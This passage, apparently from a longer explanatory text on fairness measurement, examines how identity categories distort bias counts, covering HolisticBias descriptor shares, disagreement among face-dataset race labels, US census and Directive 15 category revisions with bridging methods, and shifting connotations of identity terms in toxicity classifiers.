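The word "jewish" has a share of 1.35% whichever axis it is assigned to, but its proportion of the axis total depends on that choice. It makes up about 10% of the religion total, which is about 14 points across ten terms. If a designer moved it to the other axis, it would make up about 4% of the total there. A chart of each axis would then make Jews look much less visible in the second case, even though the text had not changed.

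The choice of words also affects the count. A page that mentions "Jews" or "Judaism" but never "Jewish" is not included in the 1.35%. Counting pronouns instead of descriptors can even change which sex appears more often. Esiobu and colleagues found "female" in 3.5% of documents and "male" in 2.7%, but in Common Crawl, 48% of documents contain "he" or a related pronoun and only 27% contain "she" or one of its forms. The researchers suggest that writers often treat men as the default and add "female" to mark an exception. If so, a high descriptor count can be a sign that writers find a group unusual.

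These percentages are not bias scores, and a low count does not necessarily cause bias. Esiobu and colleagues compared how unevenly descriptors appear on four axes with the bias that Smith and colleagues had measured on those axes in two chatbots, and found no strong relation. The test is weak because it has only four axes and the chatbots were trained on different text.

### Words with other meanings

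The largest numbers in the race column are also the least reliable. Most pages that contain "white" or "black" may be about paint, clothes or coffee, and "latin" often refers to the language. "Jewish" makes up about 10% of the religion total but 4% of the race and ethnicity total. Without "white" and "black", its share of the race and ethnicity total would also be about 10%, so those two words account for nearly all of the difference.

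A researcher can correct for a word's other meanings by reading a sample of pages. Suppose that, in 500 random pages containing "white", the word describes people in 100. The corrected share is a fifth of 8.71%, or 1.7%, a little above the 1.59% for "asian". Each ambiguous word needs its own sample, because the fraction that refers to people may be a fifth for "white" and close to one for "hispanic". Converting text to lower case also removes a useful clue, as it does with "Muslim" in Yugoslav documents, because some writers capitalize "Black" to mark it as an identity.

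Longer word lists introduce new errors. To label online comments automatically, Esiobu and colleagues had a program find terms similar to each identity label. The terms for "hindu" include "hindu-arabic", which usually describes numerals, and those for "black" include "dark-coloured". "Chinese" appears under "asian" and "mexican" under "latino", so the program counts a nationality as a race.

Ambiguous words can distort bias scores as well as counts. "Ace" is short for asexual and "pan" for pansexual, but an ace is also a playing card or an expert, and a pan is a cooking pot. Esiobu and colleagues put HolisticBias descriptors into openings such as "The Catholic grandmother worked as", let models finish the sentence, and used a classifier to find endings that showed low regard for the person. In all five models they list, "ace" and "pan" had the lowest rates of these endings on the sexual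 orientation axis. In GPT2-XL, one of the five, the full words "asexual" and "pansexual" were among the five terms with the highest rates.

The same two groups therefore appear at both ends of one model's results. The model may have missed the sexual meaning of the short words, as the researchers suggest in their remark about cooking. Or "ace" and "pan" may appear mainly in friendlier text by people who use the words for themselves. Either way, an average over the short and long forms would not describe the results for either form.

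### Four face datasets with the same labels

In photo datasets, annotators assign people to groups by judging their faces, so two datasets can use the same category names and count different people. Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, tested this on four datasets that researchers use to measure fairness: FairFace, BFW, RFW and LAOFIW. All four have categories for Black, white, East Asian and South Asian people, although some use other names, such as "Indian" for South Asian. FairFace has separate categories for East and Southeast Asians, which Khan and Fu merged.

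They trained one image classifier on each dataset, using 80% of its faces and their labels. A classifier should learn the rules the annotators followed, so its predictions on new faces approximate the labels they would have given. On unseen faces from its own dataset, each classifier matched the annotators' labels 81% to 93% of the time. On the other three datasets, average agreement fell to between 72% and 81%. Random guessing would give about 25%, so the datasets evidently share a core of rules.

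Khan and Fu then gave the same faces to all four classifiers and measured how far they agreed, using Fleiss's kappa. This statistic starts from pairs. Four classifiers form six pairs, so if three of them label a face "Asian" and one labels it "South Asian", three of the six pairs agree, or 50%. The researcher averages this over all faces and then subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

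kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the classifiers use four labels equally often, chance agreement is 25%. With observed agreement of 85%, kappa is (0.85 − 0.25) ÷ (1 − 0.25), or 0.8.

| Faces from | Black | Asian | South Asian | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFW | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
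| FairFace | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| LAOFIW | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| RFW | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Average | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.645 | 0.615 |

The classifiers agreed most about Black faces and least, on average, about white ones. Agreement was lowest for white faces in BFW and FairFace, but for South Asian faces in LAOFIW and RFW.

Khan and Fu also checked whether the disagreements were random errors. BFW and RFW contain several photographs of each person, so someone with 25 photographs gets 100 predictions across the classifiers. If 90 of these are "white", that person scores 0.9. Every category had many people with scores near 1 and a substantial number with low scores. The classifiers therefore disagreed repeatedly about particular people, and a better photograph would not have resolved the disagreement.

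For a final test, Khan and Fu collected photographs of eight ethnic groups by hand, from lists of public figures, ethnic festivals and the work of travel photographers. For each racial category, they chose two groups from places far apart.

| Category expected from geography | Ethnic group | Faces | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | Korean | 34 | 0.96 |
| Asian | Filipino | 32 | 0.47 |
| White | Icelandic | 27 | 0.94 |
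| White | Sardinian | 36 | 0.49 |
| Black | Gambian | 46 | 0.89 |
| Black | Ethiopian | 49 | 0.58 |
| South Asian | Bengali | 47 | 0.70 |
| South Asian | Balochi | 27 | 0.35 |

In every category, the classifiers agreed far more about one group than about the other. Two datasets with the same number of Black faces may both label Gambians as Black but label Ethiopians differently.

### Stereotypes or missing faces

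Khan and Fu conclude that the datasets encode racial stereotypes. They attribute the high agreement about Black faces to the narrow range of Black people in all four datasets, and they consider the white and South Asian categories broader. The ethnic samples support the claim about the Black category better than the claim about the other two. If the white category were broad in every dataset, there should have been little disagreement about Sardinians, but they scored 0.49, below Ethiopians.

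Khan and Fu partly accept another explanation, which doesn't require any annotator to hold a stereotype. Most African Americans descend from people of West or Central Africa, so a dataset that draws heavily on American photographs will contain few East Africans. Four classifiers trained on hardly any photographs of Ethiopians will label them unreliably and disagree with one another.

Khan and Fu tested whether classifiers trained on different datasets disagree because the datasets follow different labeling rules or because they lack some kinds of faces. They split each dataset into three parts, trained a classifier on each part, and had those three classifiers label faces from the other datasets. Average agreement among the three was 3% to 9% higher than among the original four classifiers, although each had only a third as much training data. The exception was LAOFIW, where agreement was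 lower. Khan and Fu infer that the datasets follow different rules and that a shortage of faces is not the main problem. But the three parts of a dataset also share its gaps and its style of photograph, which could make their classifiers agree. For example, if a dataset has no Ethiopians, all three classifiers may make the same wrong guess about them. Having each dataset's annotators label the same set of faces would be a cleaner test.

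The photographs probably matter too. In all four categories, the classifiers agreed least about the faces in FairFace, which come from a general photo collection, whereas BFW and RFW use photos of celebrities. The categories could also explain some of the lowest scores. Balochistan stretches from Pakistan into Iran, and the scheme has no Middle Eastern category. Filipinos are Southeast Asian, so a dataset whose label means "East Asian" might reasonably leave them out.

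The scores for ethnic groups are also rough. In a sample of 27 faces, each face is almost 4% of the total, and politicians and festival-goers are not a random selection of Baloch or Icelanders. Correcting for chance agreement is also difficult when everyone in a sample belongs to one group. Suppose four classifiers agree on 48 of 50 faces and split three to one on the other two. Observed agreement is 98%, but chance agreement calculated from the same 50 faces is also 98%, so kappa is about zero. Assuming a chance level of 25% instead gives a kappa of 0.97. Khan and Fu seem to have used something closer to the second method, since their scores for Koreans and Icelanders are high, but they do not state the chance level. They advise comparing kappas with one another and not reading much into any single value. The gap between 0.96 and 0.35 is wide enough to take seriously, unlike the one between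 0.49 and 0.47.

All four datasets appeared between 2018 and 2020. A modern classifier would reproduce their labels more closely, including the disagreements between them. Some newer collections, such as those of Xiang and colleagues and Diano and colleagues, use people's own answers instead of annotators' guesses. Those labels are no easier to match across datasets, because "African ancestry" and *parda* are answers to different questions.

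### What a balanced dataset guarantees

A dataset is balanced if it contains roughly equal numbers of people from each category. Balance keeps the overall error rate from depending mainly on the largest group, and it makes the error rates for all groups about equally precise. The Broward County records include only 18 Native Americans, so the figures for that group are unstable. A dataset with 1,000 people from every group would not have this problem.

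Equal totals do not guarantee variety within a category. Suppose a face-recognition dataset has 1,000 white faces and 1,000 Black faces, and that 950 of the Black faces are of West African descent and 50 are of East African descent. If a system makes errors on 2% of the West African faces and 20% of the East African faces, its error rate for Black faces is 2.9%. If its error rate for white faces is 3%, the system looks fair, even though it makes errors ten times as often on East African faces as on West African ones.

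Khan and Fu give an example from image generation. A program that sharpened blurry portraits sometimes made people from minorities look white, because most of its training faces were white. Balancing the training data by race might prevent this. But the program could still turn a blurry picture of an Ethiopian into the face of a West African, and the result would pass a check based on racial category.

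The same problem affects groups that span two axes, such as religion and ethnicity. Suppose a researcher wants 1,000 Jews for a balanced survey. A random sample from the census's religion count would include about 190 people who also wrote "Jewish" as their ethnicity, but nobody who gave it only as their ethnicity. A random sample from the ethnicity count would include about 235 people who gave it only as their ethnicity, but nobody who gave it only as their religion. Both samples would fill the quota, so the total would not show who is missing. Publishing the number of people who gave each combination of answers, and the ancestry or country of origin of those within each racial category, would let readers check this before they rely on an average.

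## When official categories are redrawn

Readers can use published combinations of answers to regroup people only while the categories keep their meaning. Official categories change in three ways. A government may give a group a new name, as US agencies did when they replaced "Negro" with "Black". It may move a category's boundary, so that the same person falls into a different group. Or the name and boundary may stay the same while the name's connotations change, which can affect how a language model scores a sentence but not who belongs to the group.

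Researchers can usually handle a renamed category easily by replacing the old label throughout a file, but a new boundary is harder because the old records may not contain the information needed to apply it.

### New names

The Census Bureau's 2010 form still had a box labeled "Black, African Am., or Negro". The Bureau then dropped "Negro" from its surveys. The federal standard that governs such forms changed later. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, the version in force before 2024 still contained "Negro" and "Far East". Dropping "Negro" did not change who the box covered, so a researcher can compare the 2010 and 2020 columns without conversion.

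Changes in group names cause more trouble in old text than in old tables. Suppose 100 documents from 1950 and 100 from 2000 mention Black Americans, but 80 of the older ones use only "Negro". A search for current descriptors finds 20 documents from 1950 and all 100 from 2000. Representation seems to have risen fivefold, although the same number of documents mention the group in both years.

A new name can also misdescribe the data under it. In January 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to use "sex" instead of "gender". In a Lancet study, *Data manipulation within the US Federal Government*, Freilich and Kesselheim (2025) compared 232 federal health datasets that agencies had modified in the following two months with archived copies. They found substantial wording changes in 114, and in 106 of these an agency had changed "gender" to "sex". Agencies had recorded the change for only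 15 of the 114. One of the altered datasets counted veterans who had used government health care in 2021, so the veterans had given their details years before the agency renamed the column.

Renaming a column from "gender" to "sex" doesn't change the question people answered. If a form asked for gender, a transgender woman may have answered "female", and a reader of the renamed column will take that as her sex at birth. In some files "sex" may be more accurate, because many forms headed "gender" offer only "male" and "female", and a clerk may have copied the answer from a birth certificate. Users need the original question to tell which case they have.

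The mistake will hardly show in an overall average. If 60 of 10,000 patients gave a gender that differs from their sex at birth, the renamed column is wrong for all 60, who make up only 0.6% of patients. A model that uses sex to interpret a blood test could make most of its avoidable errors on them, and an auditor who sorted patients by the same column could not identify them.

### Merged and divided categories

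The census category "Mulatto", for people of mixed Black and white descent, shows that a category's boundary can shift while its name stays the same. The census used the word from 1850 to 1920, except in 1900, and census takers generally decided who fitted it. They counted 2.05 million mulattoes in 1910 and 1.66 million in 1920, a fall of 19%, while the total Black population, which included mulattoes, grew from 9.8 million to 10.5 million. Census takers probably applied the category differently in the two censuses. For 1930 the Census Bureau dropped the category and told them to record anyone with both white and Black ancestry as "Negro", however small the Black share.

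A researcher can make the 1920 census figures match the 1930 ones by adding the separate "Black" and "mulatto" counts together. Dividing a merged category requires more information about each person, so the 1930 totals alone can't show how many people would have been counted as mulatto.

In 1977 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal statistics, set standard racial and ethnic categories in Statistical Policy Directive 15. The Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026) lists four races in the first version: American Indian or Alaskan Native, Asian or Pacific Islander, Black, and White. Hispanic origin was a separate ethnic category. The directive assigned a person of mixed descent the category that best matched "recognition in his community", a form of ascription. In 1997 OMB made self-identification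 the preferred method, allowed people to choose more than one race, and divided "Asian or Pacific Islander" into "Asian" and "Native Hawaiian or Other Pacific Islander".

The 2000 census revealed an education gap that the combined category had hidden. About 10.2 million people gave Asian as their only race and 399,000 gave Native Hawaiian or Other Pacific Islander, so Pacific Islanders made up less than 4% of the two groups together. Among adults aged 25 and over, about 44% of Asians and 14% of Pacific Islanders had a bachelor's degree. The combined figure would have been about 43%, close to the rate for Asians but about three times the rate for Pacific Islanders. A college that judged its outreach by the combined category could have concluded that Pacific Islanders didn't need any.

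### The 2024 revision of Directive 15

OMB revised the directive again in March 2024. It replaced the separate questions about race and Hispanic origin with one question that allows several answers, and it added a "Middle Eastern or North African" (MENA) category. The law firm Ogletree Deakins lists seven minimum categories in the new standard: the five races from 1997, Hispanic or Latino, and MENA. Agencies must also collect data on more detailed groups within these categories unless OMB grants an exemption.

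OMB combined the questions mainly because many Hispanic people did not recognise themselves in the list of races. Its notice of the revision (OMB, 2024) cites the 2020 census, in which 43.5% of people who identified as Hispanic or Latino, more than 23 million, either gave no race or had "Some Other Race" as their only race. When the Census Bureau tried a combined question on a sample of 1.2 million homes in 2015, far fewer Hispanic people chose "Some Other Race". Under the new standard, "Hispanic or Latino" by itself is a complete answer.

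Some people objected that Afro-Latinos, who are both Black and Latino, would now tick only the Latino box and not be counted as Black. The evidence is mixed. The 2015 test found no significant difference in the number of Afro-Latinos between the two formats. But when officials later interviewed Afro-Latinos, about half chose only "Hispanic or Latino" on the combined question, although all had chosen both categories when recruited.

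The interviews probably overstate the net loss. Everyone interviewed had started with both categories, so a changed answer could only remove someone from the count. The interviews did not include anyone who would have moved from one category to both. The large test captures movement in both directions, so it is the better guide to totals. The interviews still show that a person's answer can depend on the occasion, which matters to anyone trying to convert records one person at a time. OMB has made the question a priority for research.

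The MENA category met less opposition. Earlier versions of the directive classed people from the region as White, and nearly everyone who commented on the proposal wanted that to end. OMB had considered a separate category in 1997 but found no agreement on whether to define it by language or by geography. The new definition is based on origin and gives Lebanese, Iranian, Egyptian, Syrian, Iraqi and Israeli as examples. Some commenters asked for Armenians, Somalis and Sudanese to be named too. OMB declined because most people from those groups had not chosen the category in the 2015 test.

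A category based on origin does not make clear how Jews should be classified. An Israeli Jew whose grandparents came from Poland could reasonably tick "Middle Eastern or North African", "White" or both. An American Jew of the same descent would more likely tick only "White". A researcher could not tell from these answers that either person is Jewish.

### Postponed deadlines and a reversal

In September 2025, OMB (2025) postponed both deadlines below. In March 2026, it gave agencies another year to submit their plans but did not change the final deadline.

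| Requirement | Original deadline | After September 2025 | After March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies submit action plans | 28 September 2025 | 28 March 2026 | 28 March 2027 |
| All data collections comply | 28 March 2029 | 28 September 2029 | 28 September 2029 |

The standard remains in force, but the Census Bureau has dropped its plan to introduce the new question in the 2027 American Community Survey, a large annual survey that supplies detailed figures between censuses. The bureau wrote in a notice of 11 May 2026 that it would use the 1997 standards instead, as Talking Points Memo reported in *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection on Race* (2026).

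Four months later the Census Bureau proposed dropping questions about race and ethnicity from the 2030 census altogether. The bureau argues in its proposed rule, *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026), that a count meant for dividing seats in Congress "should be colorblind". The census has asked about race since 1790, according to NPR's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026). The public had until 2 November to comment.

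The rule was not yet final in mid-November. Marcum (2026), in *The Census Residency Requirements Proposed Regulation is Likely to Be Finalized*, expects the administration to adopt it, possibly after restoring the race and ethnicity questions as a concession to critics. He also expects the next administration to reverse it. A new president would take office in January 2029, little more than a year before the count.

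Removing the race questions would also affect research that relies on census data. *Commentary Warns Census Race Question Removal Could Create Data Gap* (Grossi, 2026) summarises a warning by the sociologist Paul Starr that researchers use census counts as the denominators for rates of birth, death and disease, and to check whether survey samples are representative. Fairness researchers depend on the same data, because the common method for estimating a person's race from surname and address uses census tables. If the bureau stops asking about race, there will be no new tables to replace those from 2020.

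### What a split does to a measured gap

An invented audit shows the effect of taking the MENA category out of White. A system has made decisions about 1,000 people whose records say "White". Fifty of them are Middle Eastern or North African, and the system gets 30% of their cases wrong. It gets 10% wrong for the other 950. The error rate for the old category is an average of the two, weighted by size:

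merged rate = (50 × 30% + 950 × 10%) ÷ 1,000 = 11%

The auditor compares these people with another group, for which the error rate is 15%.

| Category | People | Errors | Error rate | Compared with the group at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, before the split | 1,000 | 110 | 11% | 4 points lower |
| White, after the split | 950 | 95 | 10% | 5 points lower |
| Middle Eastern or North African | 50 | 15 | 30% | 15 points higher |

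The gap between White people and the comparison group grows from 4 points to 5, although the system's decisions are the same. An auditor comparing this year's report with last year's might think the system had become more accurate for White people. The more important finding is the group at 30%, which the old category had hidden. If the auditor reports the widest gap between any two groups, the figure rises from 4 points to 20.

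The 30% figure is rough because it comes from only 50 people. The usual approximation for sampling error gives a plausible range of 17% to 43% for the true rate. Even 17% is well above 10%, so the auditor has good reason to collect more cases, but too little data to rank this group precisely against others.

The size of the effect depends on where the data comes from. In the 2020 census, about 3.5 million people reported Middle Eastern or North African origins, or about 1.5% of everyone who reported being White, alone or with another race. At that share, the merged error rate in the example would be 10.3%, and the split would barely change the White error rate. In Dearborn, Michigan, more than half the residents reported these origins. The merged rate there would be about 20%, and the split would halve the White error rate. The white bucket in HolisticBias, which includes Middle Eastern terms,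 would need a similar split.

### The multiracial increase of 2020

A category's boundary can also move when officials change how they process the answers. The Census Bureau counted 9.0 million people of two or more races in 2010 (2.9% of the population) and 33.8 million in 2020 (10.2%). Over the same decade, the number of people counted only as White fell by 8.6%, which many news reports described as a sign of rapid demographic change.

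Much of the change happened during coding, which the Census Bureau (2024) defines as assigning a number to each response. In 2020 the bureau added lines under the "White" and "Black" boxes where people could write their origins. It also read up to 200 characters of each written answer instead of 30, and recorded up to six groups per answer instead of two. If the written origin did not belong to the ticked race under the bureau's rules, its software added a second race. For example, if a woman ticked only "White" and wrote "Argentinian", the software recorded her as both "White" and "Some Other Race".

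In *The Multiracial Complication*, Starr and Pao (2024) call the boom largely a statistical illusion. They argue that under the new procedure, the bureau confused ancestry with identity and treated a national origin as a race. The woman in the example told the bureau where her family came from, and she did not say she was multiracial.

The published counts fit this explanation. The number of people coded as White and Some Other Race rose from 1.7 million to 19.3 million, which accounts for 71% of the multiracial increase. The number of Hispanic people coded as more than one race grew from 3.0 million to 20.3 million, while the number of Hispanic people coded as White alone fell by more than half. Births and marriages cannot explain changes this large among adults in ten years.

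The American Community Survey provides another check because it used the older procedure through 2019. Its multiracial share was 3.4% that year, only half a point above the 2010 census, and 12.6% in 2021 under the new procedure. If the survey is a fair guide, gradual change up to 2019 explains about 0.5 points of the 7.3-point rise in the census share, and most of the rest came from the new form and coding. Some people may also have begun to describe themselves differently, but the survey data do not distinguish them from people whose answers the software recoded.

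The Census Bureau agrees that design and processing explain most of the increase, and it advises caution in comparing the two censuses. But it disagrees with Starr and Pao about which count is better, because it regards the 2020 figure as a fuller record of what people wrote. For a fairness audit, Starr and Pao have the stronger case if the label is meant to represent self-identification, since a person who ticks one box has chosen one race. A researcher who studies ancestry might prefer the 2020 figure. The number of people who ticked two or more boxes themselves would measure self-identification better than either published total.

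The new coding can also distort rates of events the census doesn't count, such as deaths. If the number of deaths among people recorded as White alone were the same in 2010 and 2020, dividing it by a population that is 8.6% smaller would raise the death rate by 9.4%.

### Bridging old and new records

Statisticians handle changed categories by *bridging*, which converts records from old categories to new ones using data on people classified under both. The simplest kind needs no estimation. If a record is marked "White" and also contains the written answer "Lebanese", a researcher can move it to the MENA category. The 2020 count of 3.5 million comes from detailed answers like this one. Starr and Pao's objection applies here too, because a person with Lebanese grandparents may still consider herself only White.

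Most old records contain just the broad category, so a researcher has to estimate. The procedure has four steps:

1. Find a bridge sample of people who have answered both the old question and the new one. Suppose 2,000 people chose "White" on the old form, and on the new form 1,900 of them chose "White" and 100 chose "Middle Eastern or North African".
2. Turn the answers into probabilities. A person who was White under the old standard has a 95% chance of being White under the new one and a 5% chance of being MENA.
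3. Apply the probabilities to the old records. Each of the 1,000 White people in the invented audit counts as 0.95 of a White person and 0.05 of a MENA person, which gives 950 and 50.
4. Test the method on people who were not in the bridge sample but whose answers to both questions are known.

Assigning each person to the most likely category instead would put all 1,000 under White and leave the new group empty. Drawing each person's category at random with the same probabilities would keep the totals about right but put many people in the wrong group.

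The fractional method recovers the number of people in each group but not their error rates. All 1,000 records carry the same weights, so the MENA group is assigned 5% of the people and 5% of the 110 errors. Its estimated error rate is 5.5 ÷ 50, or 11%, the same as for White people. The true rates are 30% for the MENA group and 10% for White people, so bridging with the old category alone hides the gap that the new category was meant to reveal.

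Additional information about each person helps. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 people have surnames common in the Middle East, and 40 of those identify as MENA, compared with 10 of the other 900. Records in the first set now get a MENA weight of 0.4 and the rest a weight of about 0.011. If the error rate depends only on identity, the first set contains 18 errors and the second 92. The estimated rate for MENA people becomes:

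(0.4 × 18 + 0.011 × 92) ÷ 50 ≈ 16%

That is closer to 30% but still little more than half that figure, because many people who contribute to the estimate are not MENA.

A different calculation recovers the true figure. The error rate is 18% in the first set, where 40% of people are MENA, and 10.2% in the second, where 1.1% are. Solving for the two groups' error rates gives 30% for MENA people and 10% for the others. But this works only if a MENA person with a common Middle Eastern surname has the same error rate as one named Smith. If the system's output depends on surnames, as a hiring model's might, the answer will be wrong.

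All bridging assumes that the people in the bridge sample resemble those in the old records. For example, national probabilities would place far too few people in the MENA category in Dearborn. It also assumes that people would have answered the new question the same way when the old records were made, but the Afro-Latino interviews suggest that some give different answers within a few weeks. If a clerk filled in the old record and the bridge sample used self-identification, the probabilities describe a different process from the one that produced the data.

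Estimates for small groups are also subject to sampling error. With 2,000 people in the bridge sample, the 5% estimate could be off by about one percentage point, so the audit's 50 MENA people might be anywhere from 40 to 60. With 200 people in the bridge sample, the range would be 20 to 80.

American health statisticians used bridging after the 1997 revision. The 2000 census let people choose any combination of five races, which made 31 possible answers, while most states still recorded deaths under the four older categories. To calculate death rates, the National Center for Health Statistics had to convert the census counts to the older categories. It used a survey that had asked people with several races which one best described them, and estimated the probability of each answer based on age, sex, region and other characteristics. The 2024 standard has seven categories, which allow 127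 combinations, many of them too rare for even a large survey to estimate well.

The Census Bureau had planned to bridge again. Its *Implementation of SPD 15 in the American Community Survey* (2024) scheduled bridged figures from December 2028 until December 2032, when the survey would have had five years of answers to the new question, the span it combines to produce figures for small areas. The May 2026 reversal removed the basis for that schedule. An agency or company that adopts the new categories anyway will have fewer national figures to check its own bridging against.

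### Models trained on old records

Many AI systems are trained on records that predate a change in categories and then applied to people described in the new ones. If a model does not use race as an input, the change affects only the audit, not the model's predictions. The auditor can classify the test cases under both sets of categories, using the old ones to compare results with earlier years and the new ones to look for groups hidden within the old ones.

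A model that uses race and was trained on records from before 2024 has no training examples with the value "Middle Eastern or North African". Its operators could convert that value to "White", as the old standard did, and the model would run as before, with the same errors. They could instead treat it as missing, but this could make predictions worse, since the people with missing race in the training data may have been unusual in other ways. Neither choice gives the model any information about the new group. That would require training records with the new label or bridged estimates, and errors in the bridged estimates would carry over to the model.

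Converting new answers back to the old categories is also difficult. A person who ticks only "Hispanic or Latino" on the combined form has given a complete answer, but a model built on the two older questions also requires a race. The old rules would classify someone who ticks "Black" and "Middle Eastern or North African" as Black and White, a combination that the model may associate with a different population.

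A change in a category is easiest to overlook when the category keeps its name. Suppose a hospital trains a model on patients classified by the 2010 census rules and tests it on patients classified by the 2020 rules. Both files have a column for "two or more races", so the software matches them without an error message. But many of the people in that column in the later file are Hispanic patients whom the earlier rules would have recorded as White alone. If the model's error rate for multiracial patients changes, the hospital cannot tell whether the model has got worse or the group has changed. The hospital could distinguish these explanations by reclassifying a sample of the later patients under the 2010 rules.

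## When identity words change their connotations

An identity word's connotations can change even while it refers to the same people. A sentence that sounded polite when a dataset designer wrote it may sound insulting ten years later, or the reverse, and the software that scores it may have learned the older connotation.

### How words become insults and slurs become names

"Handicapped" started out neutral. The word comes from hand in cap, a seventeenth-century bartering game, and horse racing later adopted "handicap" for the extra weight that the better horses carry. English speakers began calling disabled people handicapped in the early twentieth century, often as a gentler word than "crippled". The US Congress used it in the title of a 1975 law on educating disabled children. By the time Congress renamed the law in 1990, many disability activists preferred "disabled" or "people with disabilities".

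The psychologist Steven Pinker uses the term "euphemism treadmill" for the cycle in which a polite new word takes on the sting of the word it replaced and is then replaced itself. People use the new word in the same pitying or contemptuous remarks as the old one, so listeners come to associate it with pity or contempt. Once a replacement is common, someone who still uses an older word such as "handicapped" may seem careless or hostile even if they mean no harm.

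Other words gain an insulting sense but keep their harmless one. In *HALTT*, Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026) narrowed more than 21,000 entries from lists of offensive terms to 19 such English words. "Snowflake", for example, still means a piece of snow but is also a political insult. The researchers traced usage in American newspapers from 1770 to 1964 and in online posts from 2001 to 2024, mostly from extremist forums. Newspapers seldom printed slurs, so the method is better at finding words that became offensive than words that stopped being offensive. The study also has no texts from the decades when "handicapped" fell out of favour and activists reclaimed "queer".

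"Queer" meant "strange" for centuries and was a term of abuse for gay men by the 1890s. In 1990 activists in New York founded Queer Nation and chanted the word at marches, and universities soon began teaching queer theory. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (Dorn et al., 2024) cites research that ranks "queer" among the LGBTQ+ slurs least likely to cause offence. "Dyke" is still taboo, although lesbians have held Dyke Marches partly to reclaim the word.

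A *reclaimed term* is a slur that some members of the targeted group now use for themselves without hostility. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) adopt the philosopher Robin Jeshion's distinction between pride and insular reclamation. In pride reclamation, the word becomes an acceptable name for the group, even when outsiders use it, as "queer" has. In insular reclamation, members use the word with one another as a sign of camaraderie, but it remains unacceptable as a general name, as with the n-word.

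### Approval of "Latinx" and "Latine"

Members of a group often disagree about a word, and many may never have heard it. "Latinx" is a gender-neutral alternative to "Latino" and "Latina". Noe-Bustamante, Martinez and Lopez (2024), in *Latinx Awareness Has Doubled Among U.S. Hispanics Since 2019*, surveyed 5,078 Hispanic adults in November 2023 for the Pew Research Center. They found that 47% had heard of "Latinx" and 4% had used it to describe themselves. Among lesbian, gay and bisexual respondents, 13% had used it for themselves. Of all the Hispanic adults surveyed, 18% had heard of "Latine", a newer alternative.

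In 2023, three quarters of the people who knew "Latinx" said that nobody should use it for the Hispanic or Latino population, up from 65% in 2019. The word may have become less popular, but more people also knew it than in 2019, when only 23% of Hispanic adults did. Objectors rose from about 15% to 35% of all Hispanic adults. If nobody who knew the word in 2019 had changed their mind, about 85% of the people who learned it later would have to object to produce the 2023 figure. Each survey had different respondents, so the results cannot show how much of the rise came from changed minds.

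Even among people who have used "Latinx", most prefer another term for the group as a whole: 33% chose "Latino", 28% "Hispanic", 16% "Latinx" and 8% "Latine". Among Latinos, 74% of college graduates had heard of "Latinx", compared with 17% of those who mainly speak Spanish. A template dataset that used only "Latinx" would therefore test a model's associations with a word that many of the people it names do not know. Including "Latino" and "Hispanic" as well, and reporting each score separately, would show whether the model's associations are with the group or with one name for it.

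Preferences can also follow official use. Noe-Bustamante and colleagues point out that "Hispanic" was less familiar before the federal government adopted it and put it on the 1980 census.

### Reviewed terms in HolisticBias

Smith and colleagues asked people with relevant lived experience to review some of the terms in HolisticBias. They marked *dispreferred terms*, which are descriptors still in use that reviewers from the named group advise against, and labeled other terms "polarizing". They warn that these labels are not authoritative, because experts disagree and a word may be welcome from a member of the group but offensive from anyone else.

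The dataset includes outdated words such as "handicapped" because users may type them and because they appear in models' training data. The likelihood results support the second reason. In BlenderBot 2.0, "wheelchair-bound", a phrase that many disability organisations advise against, was among the most probable ability descriptors in sentences beginning "I love". A test limited to approved words would have missed this.

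Keeping outdated words complicates the scores because a model that has learned that "handicapped" is more dated than "disabled" will tend to get a higher Likelihood Bias than one that has not. Researchers can use the labels to calculate the score with and without the dispreferred terms, as long as they don't treat unlabelled terms as approved, since many have no label because nobody reviewed them.

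Smith and colleagues give a weaker reason for leaving out slurs. They argue that other safety measures, such as blocklists, can catch slurs more easily. But a blocklist, which is a list of forbidden words, catches a slur regardless of who uses it or what they mean. It would remove a gay man's joke about himself along with an attack on him, and it would also remove the British use of "fags" to mean cigarettes. Both arguments for keeping "handicapped" also apply to slurs, since users type them and training text contains them.

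Whether a word counts as a slur or as merely outdated depends on when the judgement is made. HolisticBias includes "queer", which a rule against slurs would probably have excluded in 1980. It also includes "trailer trash", which is plainly an insult. A better argument for excluding slurs is that most template sentences are too short to show whether a slur is being used with hostility. A designer who wanted to include them would need longer texts and ratings from the people the slurs target.

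### Identity words in toxicity classifiers

A toxicity classifier learns from comments that people have labelled to estimate how likely a text is to be abusive. Suppose 800 comments in the training data contain the word "gay", and 500 of them are abusive because the data comes from forums where people use the word as an insult. If the other words in "I am a gay man" give the classifier no information, its best estimate is 500 ÷ 800, or 62.5%, so a filter that removes everything above 50% will remove the sentence.

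Developers can correct this by adding harmless comments that contain the word. Adding 1,700 of them lowers the estimate to 500 ÷ 2,500, or 20%. The correction lasts only as long as the new mix of comments resembles what people write, and someone has to know which words need it.

This mechanism probably explains many early errors. For example, Borkan and colleagues found that an early version of Perspective gave very high toxicity scores to harmless sentences containing "gay". Dorn and colleagues cite a finding that the classifier used for New York Times comments rated tweets by contestants on *RuPaul's Drag Race* as more toxic than tweets by white nationalists. Smith and colleagues found that another classifier tended to rate sentences with "I'm" or "I love" as offensive if they also contained "gay" or "with a limb difference". Few people use the second phrase as an insult, so abusive examples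 of the exact phrase cannot explain every error.

### Harmless queer slang

Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues (2025), in *SLAyiNG*, tested two classifiers on real examples of queer slang. They searched Reddit posts, podcast transcripts, and film and television subtitles for terms from glossaries and found nearly 198,000 passages. Many of the terms, such as "read" and "mother", also have ordinary meanings, so GPT-5 Mini first picked out the passages that seemed to use the slang sense. The researchers then checked 5,973 of these by hand and kept 3,405 as correct and harmless. In a separate check by 33 volunteers, agreement with the main annotator about harm was 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement.

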